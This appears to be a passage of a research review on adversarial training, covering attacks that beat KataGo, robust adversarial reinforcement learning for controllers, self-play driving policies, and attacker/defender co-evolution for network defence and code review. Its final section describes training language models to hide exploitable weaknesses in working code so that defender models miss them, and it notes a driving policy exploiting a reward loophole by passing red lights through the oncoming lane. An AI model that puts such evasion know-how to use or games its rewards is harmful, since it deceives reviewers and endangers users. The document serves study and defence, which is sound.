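The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked weren't especially good at their games, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Go programs provide a test of this because the best ones have been far stronger than people for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and it gets stronger as it searches more positions before each move. With no search, it plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than any human.

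### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. If the opponent fills every empty point next to a group, the whole group comes off the board.

The attack exploits a mistake about groups that form a ring:

1. The adversary places a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
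2. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
3. KataGo could now save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which usually takes only a few moves. It plays elsewhere instead.
4. The adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it, which normally decides the game.

For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

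The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. A search that large takes more than an hour for each move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats every amateur, but amateurs beat the adversary because it plays Go badly. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top theory suggests that such cycles should become rarer as players get stronger, but KataGo's great strength did not protect it from this one.

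Wang and colleagues trained the adversary only on games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary's network started from random weights, partly so that it would explore strange strategies instead of becoming another strong Go player. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later versions, and finally the latest version with more and more search. Training took 2,223 GPU-days (days on one graphics processor). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, though Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%.

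The cyclic attack was the second one that Wang and colleagues found. Their earlier adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After a hand-written rule restricted when KataGo could pass, that adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the restricted program, and it learned to capture rings of stones.

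People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly win.

### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move.

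That test used an old attack. The next table shows the results of attackers that Wang et al. and Tseng et al. trained against successive versions of KataGo. All the attackers used some form of cyclic attack.

| KataGo version | Training on cyclic positions | Attacker's win rate, 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's win rate, 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | – |
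| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

The attackers trained for different lengths of time and against different opponents, so the rise in win rates after May 2023 doesn't show that KataGo was getting easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues think the December 2023 attacker happened to settle on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. The attacker they trained against the May 2024 version also did better against the December version, winning 35% of games at 65,536 positions instead of 27%, so the first attack had understated the December version's weakness.

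The May 2024 version shows how little a fixed defence may be worth. By then, KataGo's developers had added positions from Tseng and colleagues' latest attacks to its training. The attacker that had won 65% of games against the December version won only 3% against this one. Tseng and colleagues then took the attacker of May 2023 and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of what KataGo had used by that point. It won three quarters of its games. (Including all its earlier training, the attacker had used about 9% as much computation as KataGo.)

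They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then needs to capture one back but can't, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had looked dead. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness predated the attack.

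### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers were reluctant to sacrifice general strength, so only a tiny share of its training concerned the attack. Tseng and colleagues tried a much heavier dose. They started with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the victim, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
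2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary against it, starting from the adversary of the previous round.

In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary when it searched 256 positions per move. It could still beat earlier adversaries too, because its training data included games from every previous round. The adversaries also kept their ability to beat earlier victims, so the problem was not forgetting, which had stalled many earlier arms races.

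Tseng and colleagues then tested the ninth victim against three attackers it had never faced. One was the ninth adversary in the series. They trained the other two separately, without access to any of the earlier victims. The last column compares each attacker's total training, including that of the network it started from, with the combined training of the victim and the opponents it trained against.

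| Attacker | Started from | Wins at 512 positions per move | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | Eighth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| First separate attacker | A version of the original adversary from before it learned the cyclic attack | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Second separate attacker | The original cyclic adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

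All three used cyclic attacks. The ninth adversary's wins show that the victim still had a serious weakness even when it searched far more than it needed for superhuman play. But the ninth adversary had inherited the training of all the adversaries before it, an advantage most real attackers would lack.

The separate attackers are closer to what an outsider could do, and their results are mixed. At 256 positions per move, the first one was winning more than 60% of its games after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit undefended KataGo. At 4,096 positions, both separate attackers nearly always lost and had stopped improving, whereas the original adversary had beaten undefended KataGo in 97% of games. The nine rounds therefore made the program harder to attack when it searched deeply.

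The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary games. At 4,096 positions per move, the ninth victim lost 66% of its games against the version of KataGo it had started from.

The adversaries of rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the victims they were trained to beat, unless those victims searched very little. But the ninth adversary also beat all the earlier victims, even when they searched 4,096 positions per move. The weaker adversaries had probably got stuck, and some had trained only briefly. If the experiment had ended after round eight, the defence might have looked successful. A defender who judges progress by the latest training opponent can mistake a weak opponent for a strong defence, much as Huang and colleagues suspected in AlphaStar's league.

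The computation needed for attacks limited the number of rounds. Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the nine victims. Tseng and colleagues also cut some attacks short to save computation, which affected the quality of the rounds because they were unsure how much a victim learned from training against a weak adversary.

### Was the network design to blame?

KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer suggested that the network might have learned to judge whether a group is safe using a local method that fails for large groups. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might not have this problem.

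Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. It reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move. An attacker they adapted from the original adversary beat it in 78% of games, even at 65,536 positions. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer searched 512 positions. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only its equal may never have a reason to explore the positions these attackers create.

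*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with a network that alternates between the two designs. On 24 recorded games from the cyclic adversary, the network reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. This suggests that it evaluates rings more accurately. But the games came from an attack on a different program, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their own network.

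KataGo has changed considerably since its May 2024 version. Its volunteers and outside contributors released stronger networks in March and April 2026. KataGo moved to transformers later that year, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. Neither development is much evidence for or against robustness. The project's website, *KataGo Distributed Training*, rates networks only against other KataGo networks, so its ratings wouldn't reveal a weakness they all share.

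In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin planned to avoid fights and hold safe territory, and that he won the deciding game that way. The match also leaves open whether the new networks still misjudge rings, because Shin played good conventional Go with a head start. Someone would have to train a new attacker against those networks to find out.

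### One lineage or a population?

The nine adversaries were closer to nine versions of one opponent than to a population. Each started as a copy of the previous one, and all of them attacked rings of stones. They adapted, but only while the victim was frozen. The experiment therefore tested an arms race with a single lineage of attackers, and it provides much less evidence about what a varied group would have done.

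More variety among the attackers might have helped, because their starting points affected what they found. A single lineage can keep refining one idea and miss other weaknesses. The attacker that found the gift attack started from a version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings. The first separate attacker also started from that version, and it set up an unusually complicated ring that left many of its own stones open to capture.

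The results also give a reason to doubt that training against more opponents would be enough. From round to round, the adversaries changed the size and shape of the group inside the ring, and where on the board they built it. These differences are small to a person, and anyone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the rest. The victims, however, had to learn to handle new versions even after training on several old ones. Rings vary in size and in how tightly they are connected, and the groups inside and around them vary just as much. If a network has to learn each combination separately, no practical number of opponents will cover them all.

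The compute needed to find attacks makes this worse. Training twenty attackers, each with as much compute as the first separate one, would take about 28,000 GPU-days. That is roughly as much as the ninth victim's entire training, including KataGo's original self-play and all the adversaries it faced. The first separate attacker could also beat the ninth victim only when the victim searched relatively little.

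But there are signs that the victims learned something general. When KataGo's developers added positions from a new cyclic attack to its training data in 2024, the new attack's win rate fell faster than the original attack's had in 2023. Wang and colleagues also found that their adversary needed more training to gain each percentage point of win rate against a defended KataGo than against an undefended one. They think that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks require too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, provided that researchers find more efficient ways to produce them or train networks that generalize better from a few.

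In theory, Go suits repeated attack and defence, because both players see the whole board and a single fixed policy could cope with every opponent. The difficulty is getting a network to learn that policy from the opponents it plays.

Tseng and colleagues name lack of diversity in training and poor generalization as the two main gaps. They suggest that PSRO might discover strategies like the cyclic attack on its own and train the program to withstand them. Wang and colleagues also list PSRO, AlphaStar's league and Czempin and Gleave's method as possible improvements on self-play, though these would need more computation. Neither group tested these suggestions in Go, and no top-level Go program trained by PSRO or in a league with exploiters appears to have been published.

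PSRO would have to solve the same search problem as the attackers, and a learner that starts from a strong Go network may only become slightly better at ordinary Go. Wang and colleagues needed a random starting point, a long sequence of increasingly strong victims and more than 2,000 GPU-days to find the cyclic attack. In a useful first experiment, smaller than full PSRO, researchers could train several attackers from separate random starts, train one victim against all of them, and give a second victim the same total computation in a single lineage like Tseng and colleagues'. They could then train new attackers against both victims.

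## Does training against many disturbances make controllers robust?

Unlike a Go program, a walking robot usually has no opponent. It is more likely to fail because the floor is slippery or its load is heavier than the simulator assumed. Control engineers often plan for these conditions as if an opponent had chosen them, because a controller that withstands the worst disturbance of a given size also withstands every accidental disturbance of that size.

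### Control as a game

H-infinity control, a branch of robust control theory, makes this game precise. At each time step t, the controller applies a force and a disturbance w_t pushes the system. The cost of a step grows with the square of the system's error and the square of the controller's effort. The problem is to find

min over controllers, max over disturbances, of Σ over t of [ cost_t − γ² × w_t² ]

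The formula subtracts γ² times the squared size of each push from the total cost, without limiting how large the pushes can be. If the system starts at rest and a controller keeps the result at or below zero, the total cost can't exceed γ² times the total squared size of the pushes, whatever pattern they follow. A smaller γ gives a stronger guarantee.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example in which the error is a single number x:

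next x = 2.7x − 0.45 × force − 0.15 × push

Without control, the error x almost triples at every step. The controller applies a force of k times x, the loss at each step is x² + force², and γ² is 2.07. The table shows the results for three values of k when an adversary keeps applying disturbances of size 1 in the most damaging pattern.

| Controller | Error left after one step without a push | Cost per step under the worst push | Adversary's charge per step |
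|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4.6 | 63% | 3.64 | 2.07 |
| k = 5.5 | 23% | 1.17 | 2.07 |
| k = 6.6 | −27% (it overshoots) | 1.88 | 2.07 |

All three controllers are stable in calm conditions. But against k = 4.6, the adversary does 3.64 points of damage per step and is penalized only 2.07, so it can gain without limit by pushing forever. It doesn't gain by pushing against the other two. The equilibrium controller is close to k = 5.5.

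### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

For linear systems like this one, engineers can calculate the answer. Legged robots are too complicated for that, so Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained both sides with reinforcement learning. They argued that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the difference acts like a force opposing the foot's motion. A policy that withstands well-chosen forces should therefore withstand many simulator errors, without anyone having to list them in advance.

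The method, known as RARL, alternates between training the controller against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against the frozen controller. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's. The adversary pushes at points the researchers chose, such as the robot's feet, and they cap its force instead of penalizing it for using force. The higher the cap, the more training concentrates on the worst cases.

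Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with ordinary reinforcement learning on five simulated tasks, with 50 training runs per task. The two methods did equally well on the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart. On the other four, RARL had a higher average score even when nothing disturbed the robot. The gap was smaller between each method's best policies. RARL's best two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but its best one-legged hopper scored 3,590, compared with 3,614. RARL policies also performed better when the researchers changed the robots' mass or friction.

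The adversaries learned sensible tactics. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, they pushed in the direction it was already going, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have helped the controller slow the cart down.

Pinto and colleagues also froze the finished policies and trained new adversaries against them. The RARL policies again did better than the ordinary ones. This attack was adaptive, but each new adversary pushed at the same points as the one used in training, so RARL had prepared the policy for this kind of attack.

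### How alternating training can destabilize a controller

Zhang, Hu and Başar applied the same alternating procedure to linear systems, where they could check each step exactly. They started their example with k = 4.6 and no disturbance, which seems reasonable because this controller is stable. The procedure then trained the adversary against the frozen controller. The adversary could gain without limit, so its updates led directly to a disturbance that made the error grow forever. Training can't continue after that because the objective is infinite.

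Starting with k = 6.6 avoids this problem, and the adversary settles on a push of about 2.56 times the error. But another problem appears when the controller trains against that frozen adversary. The controller minimizes its own cost minus the adversary's charge, which grows with the error. With k = 3, the controller's cost per step is 10x² and the adversary's charge is 13.6x², so any error lowers the total. The error shrinks by only about 3% per step, so this continues for a long time. The controller can therefore improve its score by becoming less stable, and with enough updates it does, even if each update is small.

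This second failure depends on the charge, so it doesn't apply directly to RARL's robots, whose adversaries have a cap instead. But it shows that two sides can each improve against a frozen opponent while the system they share gets worse.

Zhang, Hu and Başar solve this problem by letting the controller take only one small step at a time and finding the adversary's best response before each step. They proved that this method reaches the equilibrium and keeps the controller robust throughout, provided that the initial controller passes the H-infinity test. If it doesn't, a preliminary stage adjusts it until it does. In their example, this stage repaired the controller with k = 4.6, and afterwards even simple simultaneous updates reached the equilibrium. The proof covers only linear systems, and nobody has an equally simple test for whether a neural network that controls a legged robot is a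 safe starting controller.

### Training against several adversaries

RARL uses one adversary at a time, and as the example of the robot in the wind showed, one adversary may be unable to represent a threat that could come from either side. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained one controller against n adversaries, a method they call RAP (robustness via adversary populations):

1. At the start of each episode, draw one of the n adversaries with equal probability.
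2. At every step, add the adversary's action to the controller's, so that the robot's motors receive the sum.
3. After a batch of episodes, update the controller with PPO on all of them, and update each adversary on the episodes in which it played.

The adversary's action can be at most a quarter as large as the controller's. The researchers limit the two actions separately, because if they limited only the sum, the controller could cancel the adversary by always pushing as hard as possible.

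Vinitsky and colleagues compared RAP with domain randomization, the more common approach, in which an engineer has to decide which physical parameters might differ from reality and by how much. They cite cases in which domain randomization worked on physical machines, including a robot that pushed a puck to a target and a quadcopter that flew with a policy trained only in simulation. In their own experiment, they gave domain randomization an advantage by training its policies on the same ranges of mass and friction that they used to choose settings for the other methods.

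The final test used eight new combinations of high and low friction on different parts of the robot and the floor. The table gives the average score over the eight combinations and the lowest of the eight. Each method had ten training runs and the same total amount of experience.

| Trained against | Hopper, average | Hopper, lowest | Cheetah, average | Cheetah, lowest | Ant, average | Ant, lowest |
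|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 410 | 5,592 | 4,400 | 2,908 | 130 |
| One adversary | 913 | 490 | 5,664 | 5,110 | 3,206 | 420 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 600 | 6,046 | 4,960 | 3,272 | 210 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 580 | 6,406 | 5,560 | 3,203 | 160 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 1,560 | 3,656 | 2,800 | 3,613 | 700 |

In Hopper, training against three adversaries gave a far higher average score than training against one, and about the same score as domain randomization. In Cheetah, five adversaries gave the highest average score, but runs of the same method often differed by more than 1,000 points, so it is uncertain whether five is better than three. In Ant, training against a population gave almost no improvement in average score over a single adversary.

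Training against a population of adversaries clearly gave the best worst-case score for only one of the three robots, Cheetah. In Hopper, the controller trained against three adversaries scored about 2,200 on five of the tests and about 600 on the other three, where it barely beat a controller trained with no adversary. Domain randomization scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight, so its average was similar but its lowest score was much higher. In Ant, training against one adversary gave a better lowest score than training against three or five, although all these scores were poor.

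Domain randomization failed in Cheetah because of the range of friction used in training. The controller learned to do very well on the most slippery floors at the expense of the others. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. The EPOpt method reduces this problem by training only on the random settings where the controller scores worst.

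In Hopper, the average score rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then tended to fall as the number increased to the maximum of eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that larger populations did worse because each adversary got less training, but they didn't test this by training larger populations for longer. They also ask whether a single adversary with a source of randomness would do just as well. Testing that would be valuable because it would separate the effect of the number of adversaries from the effect of the variety of their attacks.

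The type of disturbance matters too. On the settings used for tuning, Hopper controllers trained against a single adversary scored slightly lower than those trained without one (1,094 compared with 1,182), whereas Pinto and colleagues had found that one adversary helped. Vinitsky and colleagues think the results may differ because Pinto and colleagues carefully chose where the adversary could push.

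Vinitsky and colleagues tested their controllers against what they describe as new adversaries by swapping adversaries between training runs. Controllers trained against one adversary scored well against their own and very badly against those from other runs, while controllers trained against three did well against nearly all of them. Because none of the swapped adversaries had trained against the controller it faced, this is a weaker test than training an attacker against the finished policy, as Pinto and colleagues had done three years earlier. Training against three adversaries may have removed the weaknesses that a newly trained attacker would exploit, or only those that adversaries from similar runs exploit.

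### Adversaries that make the task impossible

Anyone who trains an adversary has to decide how strong it can be. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the controller from achieving its task. A robot that falls over whatever it does learns nothing. The same problem, called disengagement, stalls arms races between simulated populations.

In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a study of car control, versions of RARL did badly on both safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong for the driver to recover. The best results came from a form of fictitious self-play with a partly cooperative reward for the adversary. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that the adversary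 tends to get ahead because, when a system is hard to stabilize, destabilizing it is easier to learn than keeping it stable.

One remedy is to strengthen the adversary gradually. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) does this by adjusting how tightly it restrains the adversary, and reports better results than earlier methods on two tasks. Another remedy is to allow only failures that the learner could have prevented. For example, a driving program can learn more from a car that cuts in with enough room to brake than from one that appears a metre ahead at full speed. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) describes earlier driving research in which a teacher proposed difficult but solvable scenarios, which made the driving policies more robust in rare situations.

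Training still needs a way to determine whether a scenario is solvable. PAIRED, a method from 2020, uses a second learner for this. It rewards the adversary for regret, which is the second learner's score minus the first learner's score in the same environment.

| Conditions | First learner's score | Second learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light breeze | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Strong wind | 2 | 8 | 6 |
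| Hurricane | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes the first learner's score chooses a hurricane, in which neither learner can walk, so the first learner gains nothing from training there. If the adversary instead maximizes regret, the gap between the second learner's score and the first's, it chooses a strong wind in which the second learner scores higher. This method depends on the second learner being good enough. If neither learner has learned to walk in a strong wind, regret is zero there too, and the adversary has no reason to choose it.

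Samvelyan's MAESTRO method combines regret with a population of opponents. For each opponent, it stores the environments in which the learner's regret against that opponent was high. In the two games tested, laser tag and car racing, the most useful pairing was not simply the opponent and the environment that each had the highest average regret. An ordinary racing opponent may be very hard to beat on one particular track, and drawing opponents and environments separately can miss such combinations.

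Regret works less well when the adversary is another player rather than the designer of the environment. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* points out that such a player can create regret by cooperating with the second learner and sabotaging the first. As with its diversity bonus, the paper's solution is to require every adversary to be rational, meaning that it must be a best response to some possible partner.

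In the paper's example, the victim chooses A or B and its partner chooses between several actions. One of them, E, makes the victim lose a point whichever it chooses. An adversary trained only to hurt the victim always plays E, so the victim cannot improve. But E is never the best reply to anything, so the new rule forbids it. If the victim always plays A, the adversary must play D, which is the best reply to B. Now the victim can gain by playing B more often. It ends up playing A and B with equal probability, which earns at least 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

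Checking every possible partner would be impractical for neural networks, so the method, rational policy gradient, gives each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary tries only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator calculates how its behaviour will change what the adversary learns, and adjusts that behaviour so that the adversary exposes the victim's weaknesses. The researchers discard the manipulators after training. They report that the method prevented sabotage and outperformed earlier methods in several cooperative games.

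Rational policy gradient's rule changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because the policy that hurts the victim most is also a best response to the victim. The method therefore wouldn't stop RARL's adversary from knocking over a robot. It suits problems where the other agents have their own goals, as people in traffic do.

### One driving policy, many kinds of driver

Traffic can produce difficult situations even when nobody is trying to cause a crash. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely against versions of itself in a simulator called Gigaflow. Each simulated world held up to 150 road users, all controlled by one neural network with three million weights. During training, a second network of the same size predicted each road user's future reward. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years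 of driving, and took less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

The variety comes from settings that the simulator draws at random for each road user. These include its size (from a pedestrian to a large vehicle), how strongly it accelerates and steers, and how much weight it gives to collisions, comfort, red lights and staying in its lane. Some drivers are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Each driver has access to its own settings but not to the others', so it has to handle every kind of driver.

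Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also disrupted some drivers in ways those drivers couldn't detect. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The policy learned only from the experience of the other drivers who had to deal with them.

Gigaflow therefore gets a wide range of behaviour from a single policy, and because all the drivers share one network, they adapt together. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a later driving simulator, calls the approach a combination of self-play and domain randomization. Training one network takes much less compute than training a hundred separate ones, but the drivers may share blind spots, as Go programs do when they train only against themselves. *SHRED* (2026) moves away from this design by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians different physics, rewards and ways of choosing goals.

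Without further training, the Gigaflow policy beat the best specialized programs on three driving benchmarks. The traffic in these benchmarks follows hand-written rules or recorded human routes, so the policy faced opponents from outside its training population. In one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. Most of the rest came from other cars swerving into it or from scenarios that began with a collision already under way.

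In the best-known result, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than three million kilometres, between incidents. The paper compares this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States. But in the Gigaflow test, every road user was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first, and the researchers also reduced the random noise in the simulation. The result shows that a city full of these careful drivers would have very few accidents, but not how often one of them would crash among human road users.

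None of the benchmarks includes a driver trained to make this policy crash, either. A suitable attack would freeze the policy, train another road user against it, and count only the crashes that a second driving policy could have avoided in the same situation. This would apply the idea behind PAIRED to testing instead of training.

### When other drivers follow different conventions

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. Each of their networks was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's two networks combined and had far less training. The better of their two policies, trained on 57 years of driving, collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow on one of the benchmarks. However, it scored only 29 out of 100 compared with Gigaflow's 93,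 and much of the gap came from traffic rules.

Some of the policy's mistakes came from gaps in the reward. The simulator penalized drivers for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. A varied population of drivers can't correct a mistake like this, because they all have the same loophole.

The researchers also checked whether random settings produced different drivers. Vehicles with a very low penalty for collisions made up a tenth of the traffic, so about 19% of pairs should include at least one, but these vehicles were involved in 49% of collisions. The penalty for leaving the road had less effect. Very low values made a difference, but all vehicles with a penalty above a quarter of the maximum avoided the edge equally well. A wide range of settings can therefore produce less varied driving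 than the range suggests.

A more basic problem appeared at intersections. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the cars changed the outcome only once. The two copies of the policy had learned to avoid each other in a way that had almost nothing to do with the rule human drivers would expect them to follow. The policy also relied too much on cooperation. When it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met oncoming traffic, both cars sometimes stopped and neither made room for the other.

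In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy is safe even against an opponent who has learned a different equilibrium. Driving, by contrast, has many incompatible equilibria. Everyone can drive on the left or everyone can drive on the right, but a driver who has learned one convention is dangerous among people who follow the other. More self-play may make a policy better at its own convention without bringing it closer to the human one.

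A little human data may be enough to fix this. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reward a policy for reaching its goal safely and penalize it for straying too far from 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Comparable methods that learn only by imitation use 2,500 times as much data. The resulting policies coordinated with recorded human drivers whose data they hadn't seen, and training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses a large model of human driving as the reference. Human recordings supply the particular convention that people follow, which random settings might never produce.

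### From simulation to the road

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and they say that nobody can make claims about their policies in the physical world until researchers have transferred them there. Their policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from cameras and other sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses policies that drive from images instead. After a small adjustment to how they process those images, these policies also did well on benchmarks made from real-world recordings. This is closer to a real-world test, but a recording can't react to the policy as real traffic would.

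PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play as part of how the company trains autonomous trucks for rare and dangerous interactions. Judging whether self-play makes these trucks safer would require comparing their record on real roads with that of trucks trained another way.

Sisask and colleagues in Tartu concluded that their policies still collided and left the road too often for real use. They also simulated cars that detect everything around them perfectly. They plan to add hidden objects and sensor errors to training, which would randomize what the driver sees as well as how the other drivers behave.

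## Does co-evolution improve defences for networks, code and language models?

Attackers can often study security software before they try to defeat it. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, point out that a program trained to defend a network often can't keep learning once it is in use, so it has to learn what it needs to know about attackers beforehand.

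### Attackers and defenders of networks

Researchers tried co-evolution on network defence before most of the current work on reinforcement learning. In 2017 Erik Hemberg, Una-May O'Reilly and colleagues at MIT introduced RIVALS, a project that evolved attackers and defenders of simulated peer-to-peer networks. An attacker chose which servers to disable, and a defender chose how to route messages to keep the network working. RIVALS kept archives of past opponents, like the hall of fame in earlier work.

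Newer defenders are mostly trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The CAGE Challenges, a widely used set of tests, are public competitions that use an open-source simulator called CybORG. Entrants train a "Blue" agent to protect a network from "Red" attackers. The first two challenges used a small company network and the third used a network of drones (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). But the attackers never change. The second challenge scored entries against three fixed attackers, and *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes a winning entry that had trained against two scripted ones. Palmer and colleagues object that ranking entries against the attackers they trained on "encourages solutions that over-fit to known adversaries".

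Palmer and colleagues applied double oracle to the second and fourth challenges, training each new attacker or defender against a mixture of the existing opponents. They let each side compute its responses with several learning methods instead of one, because many teams have published their own methods for these simulators. They prove that this keeps double oracle's guarantee of convergence.

The main difficulty is that every response takes a long time to train. To speed this up, they reuse what earlier responses learned. A trained policy usually comes with a value function, Φ, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from a given situation. When a new policy trains, it receives an extra reward at each step:

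extra reward = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here γ is the usual discount on future rewards. The new policy is rewarded as soon as it reaches situations that looked promising under earlier policies, so it gets feedback before an attack ends. Over a whole episode the extra rewards cancel, apart from a term that depends on the starting situation, so they don't change which policy is best. Palmer and colleagues found that this method could produce much stronger defenders than ordinary training.

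Another shortcut was to start each response from an already trained network. This made the rounds shorter, but in the second challenge the process converged only after further full-length rounds in which the attackers started from random weights. The starting point had also mattered in Tseng and colleagues' attacks on Go programs. If attackers all start from the same point and stop improving, the defence may be weaker than it looks.

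By the end, new attackers that learned struggled to find tactics that worked. This is better evidence than a score against scripted attackers, because the new attackers had trained against the current defenders. Palmer and colleagues describe the result only as assurance against a worst-case opponent with limited computing power. The attackers are also limited to the actions that CybORG offers, and a real intruder may do something the simulator leaves out.

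### Rewards decided by running the code

In code review, running the program can show whether an attack works. Pahwa and colleagues use this to train attacker language models that hide weaknesses in code and defender models that look for them. The attacker receives part of a real application, a change that completes a development task, and a known class of weakness. It then edits the change so that the program still works but contains a weakness of that class. In 30% of cases it has to make a harmless edit instead, so the defender can't succeed just by recognizing code that a model wrote. The defender sees the edited change and reports whether the code is vulnerable and how confident it is in that judgment.

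An isolated copy of the application then runs the change. The attacker's reward is

reward = F × (1 − q)

F is 1 if the change applies, builds, passes the tests, performs its intended function and matches its assignment, which for a vulnerable change means that a real exploit succeeds. Otherwise F is 0. q is four frozen defenders' average confidence in the correct answer. An attacker gets no reward for code that doesn't work, even if it fools the defenders, but it does get rewarded for harmless changes that cause false alarms.

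Pahwa and colleagues compared running the exploit with using an automatic tool that inspects code without running it. Of 191 changes that no exploit could trigger, the tool flagged 35 as vulnerable. Training with the tool's verdicts would have rewarded attackers for code that only looked dangerous.

The four attackers and four defenders are adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared language model that never changes. Each adapter has about 0.1% as many weights as the model, which has seven billion, so one machine can hold all eight policies. Running the code takes more time than running the models. In Czempin and Gleave's Laser Tag experiment, adding opponents multiplied the compute needed for training, but in the main comparisons here, each run is limited to 2,000 attacker-written changes in total, whether it has one attacker or four.

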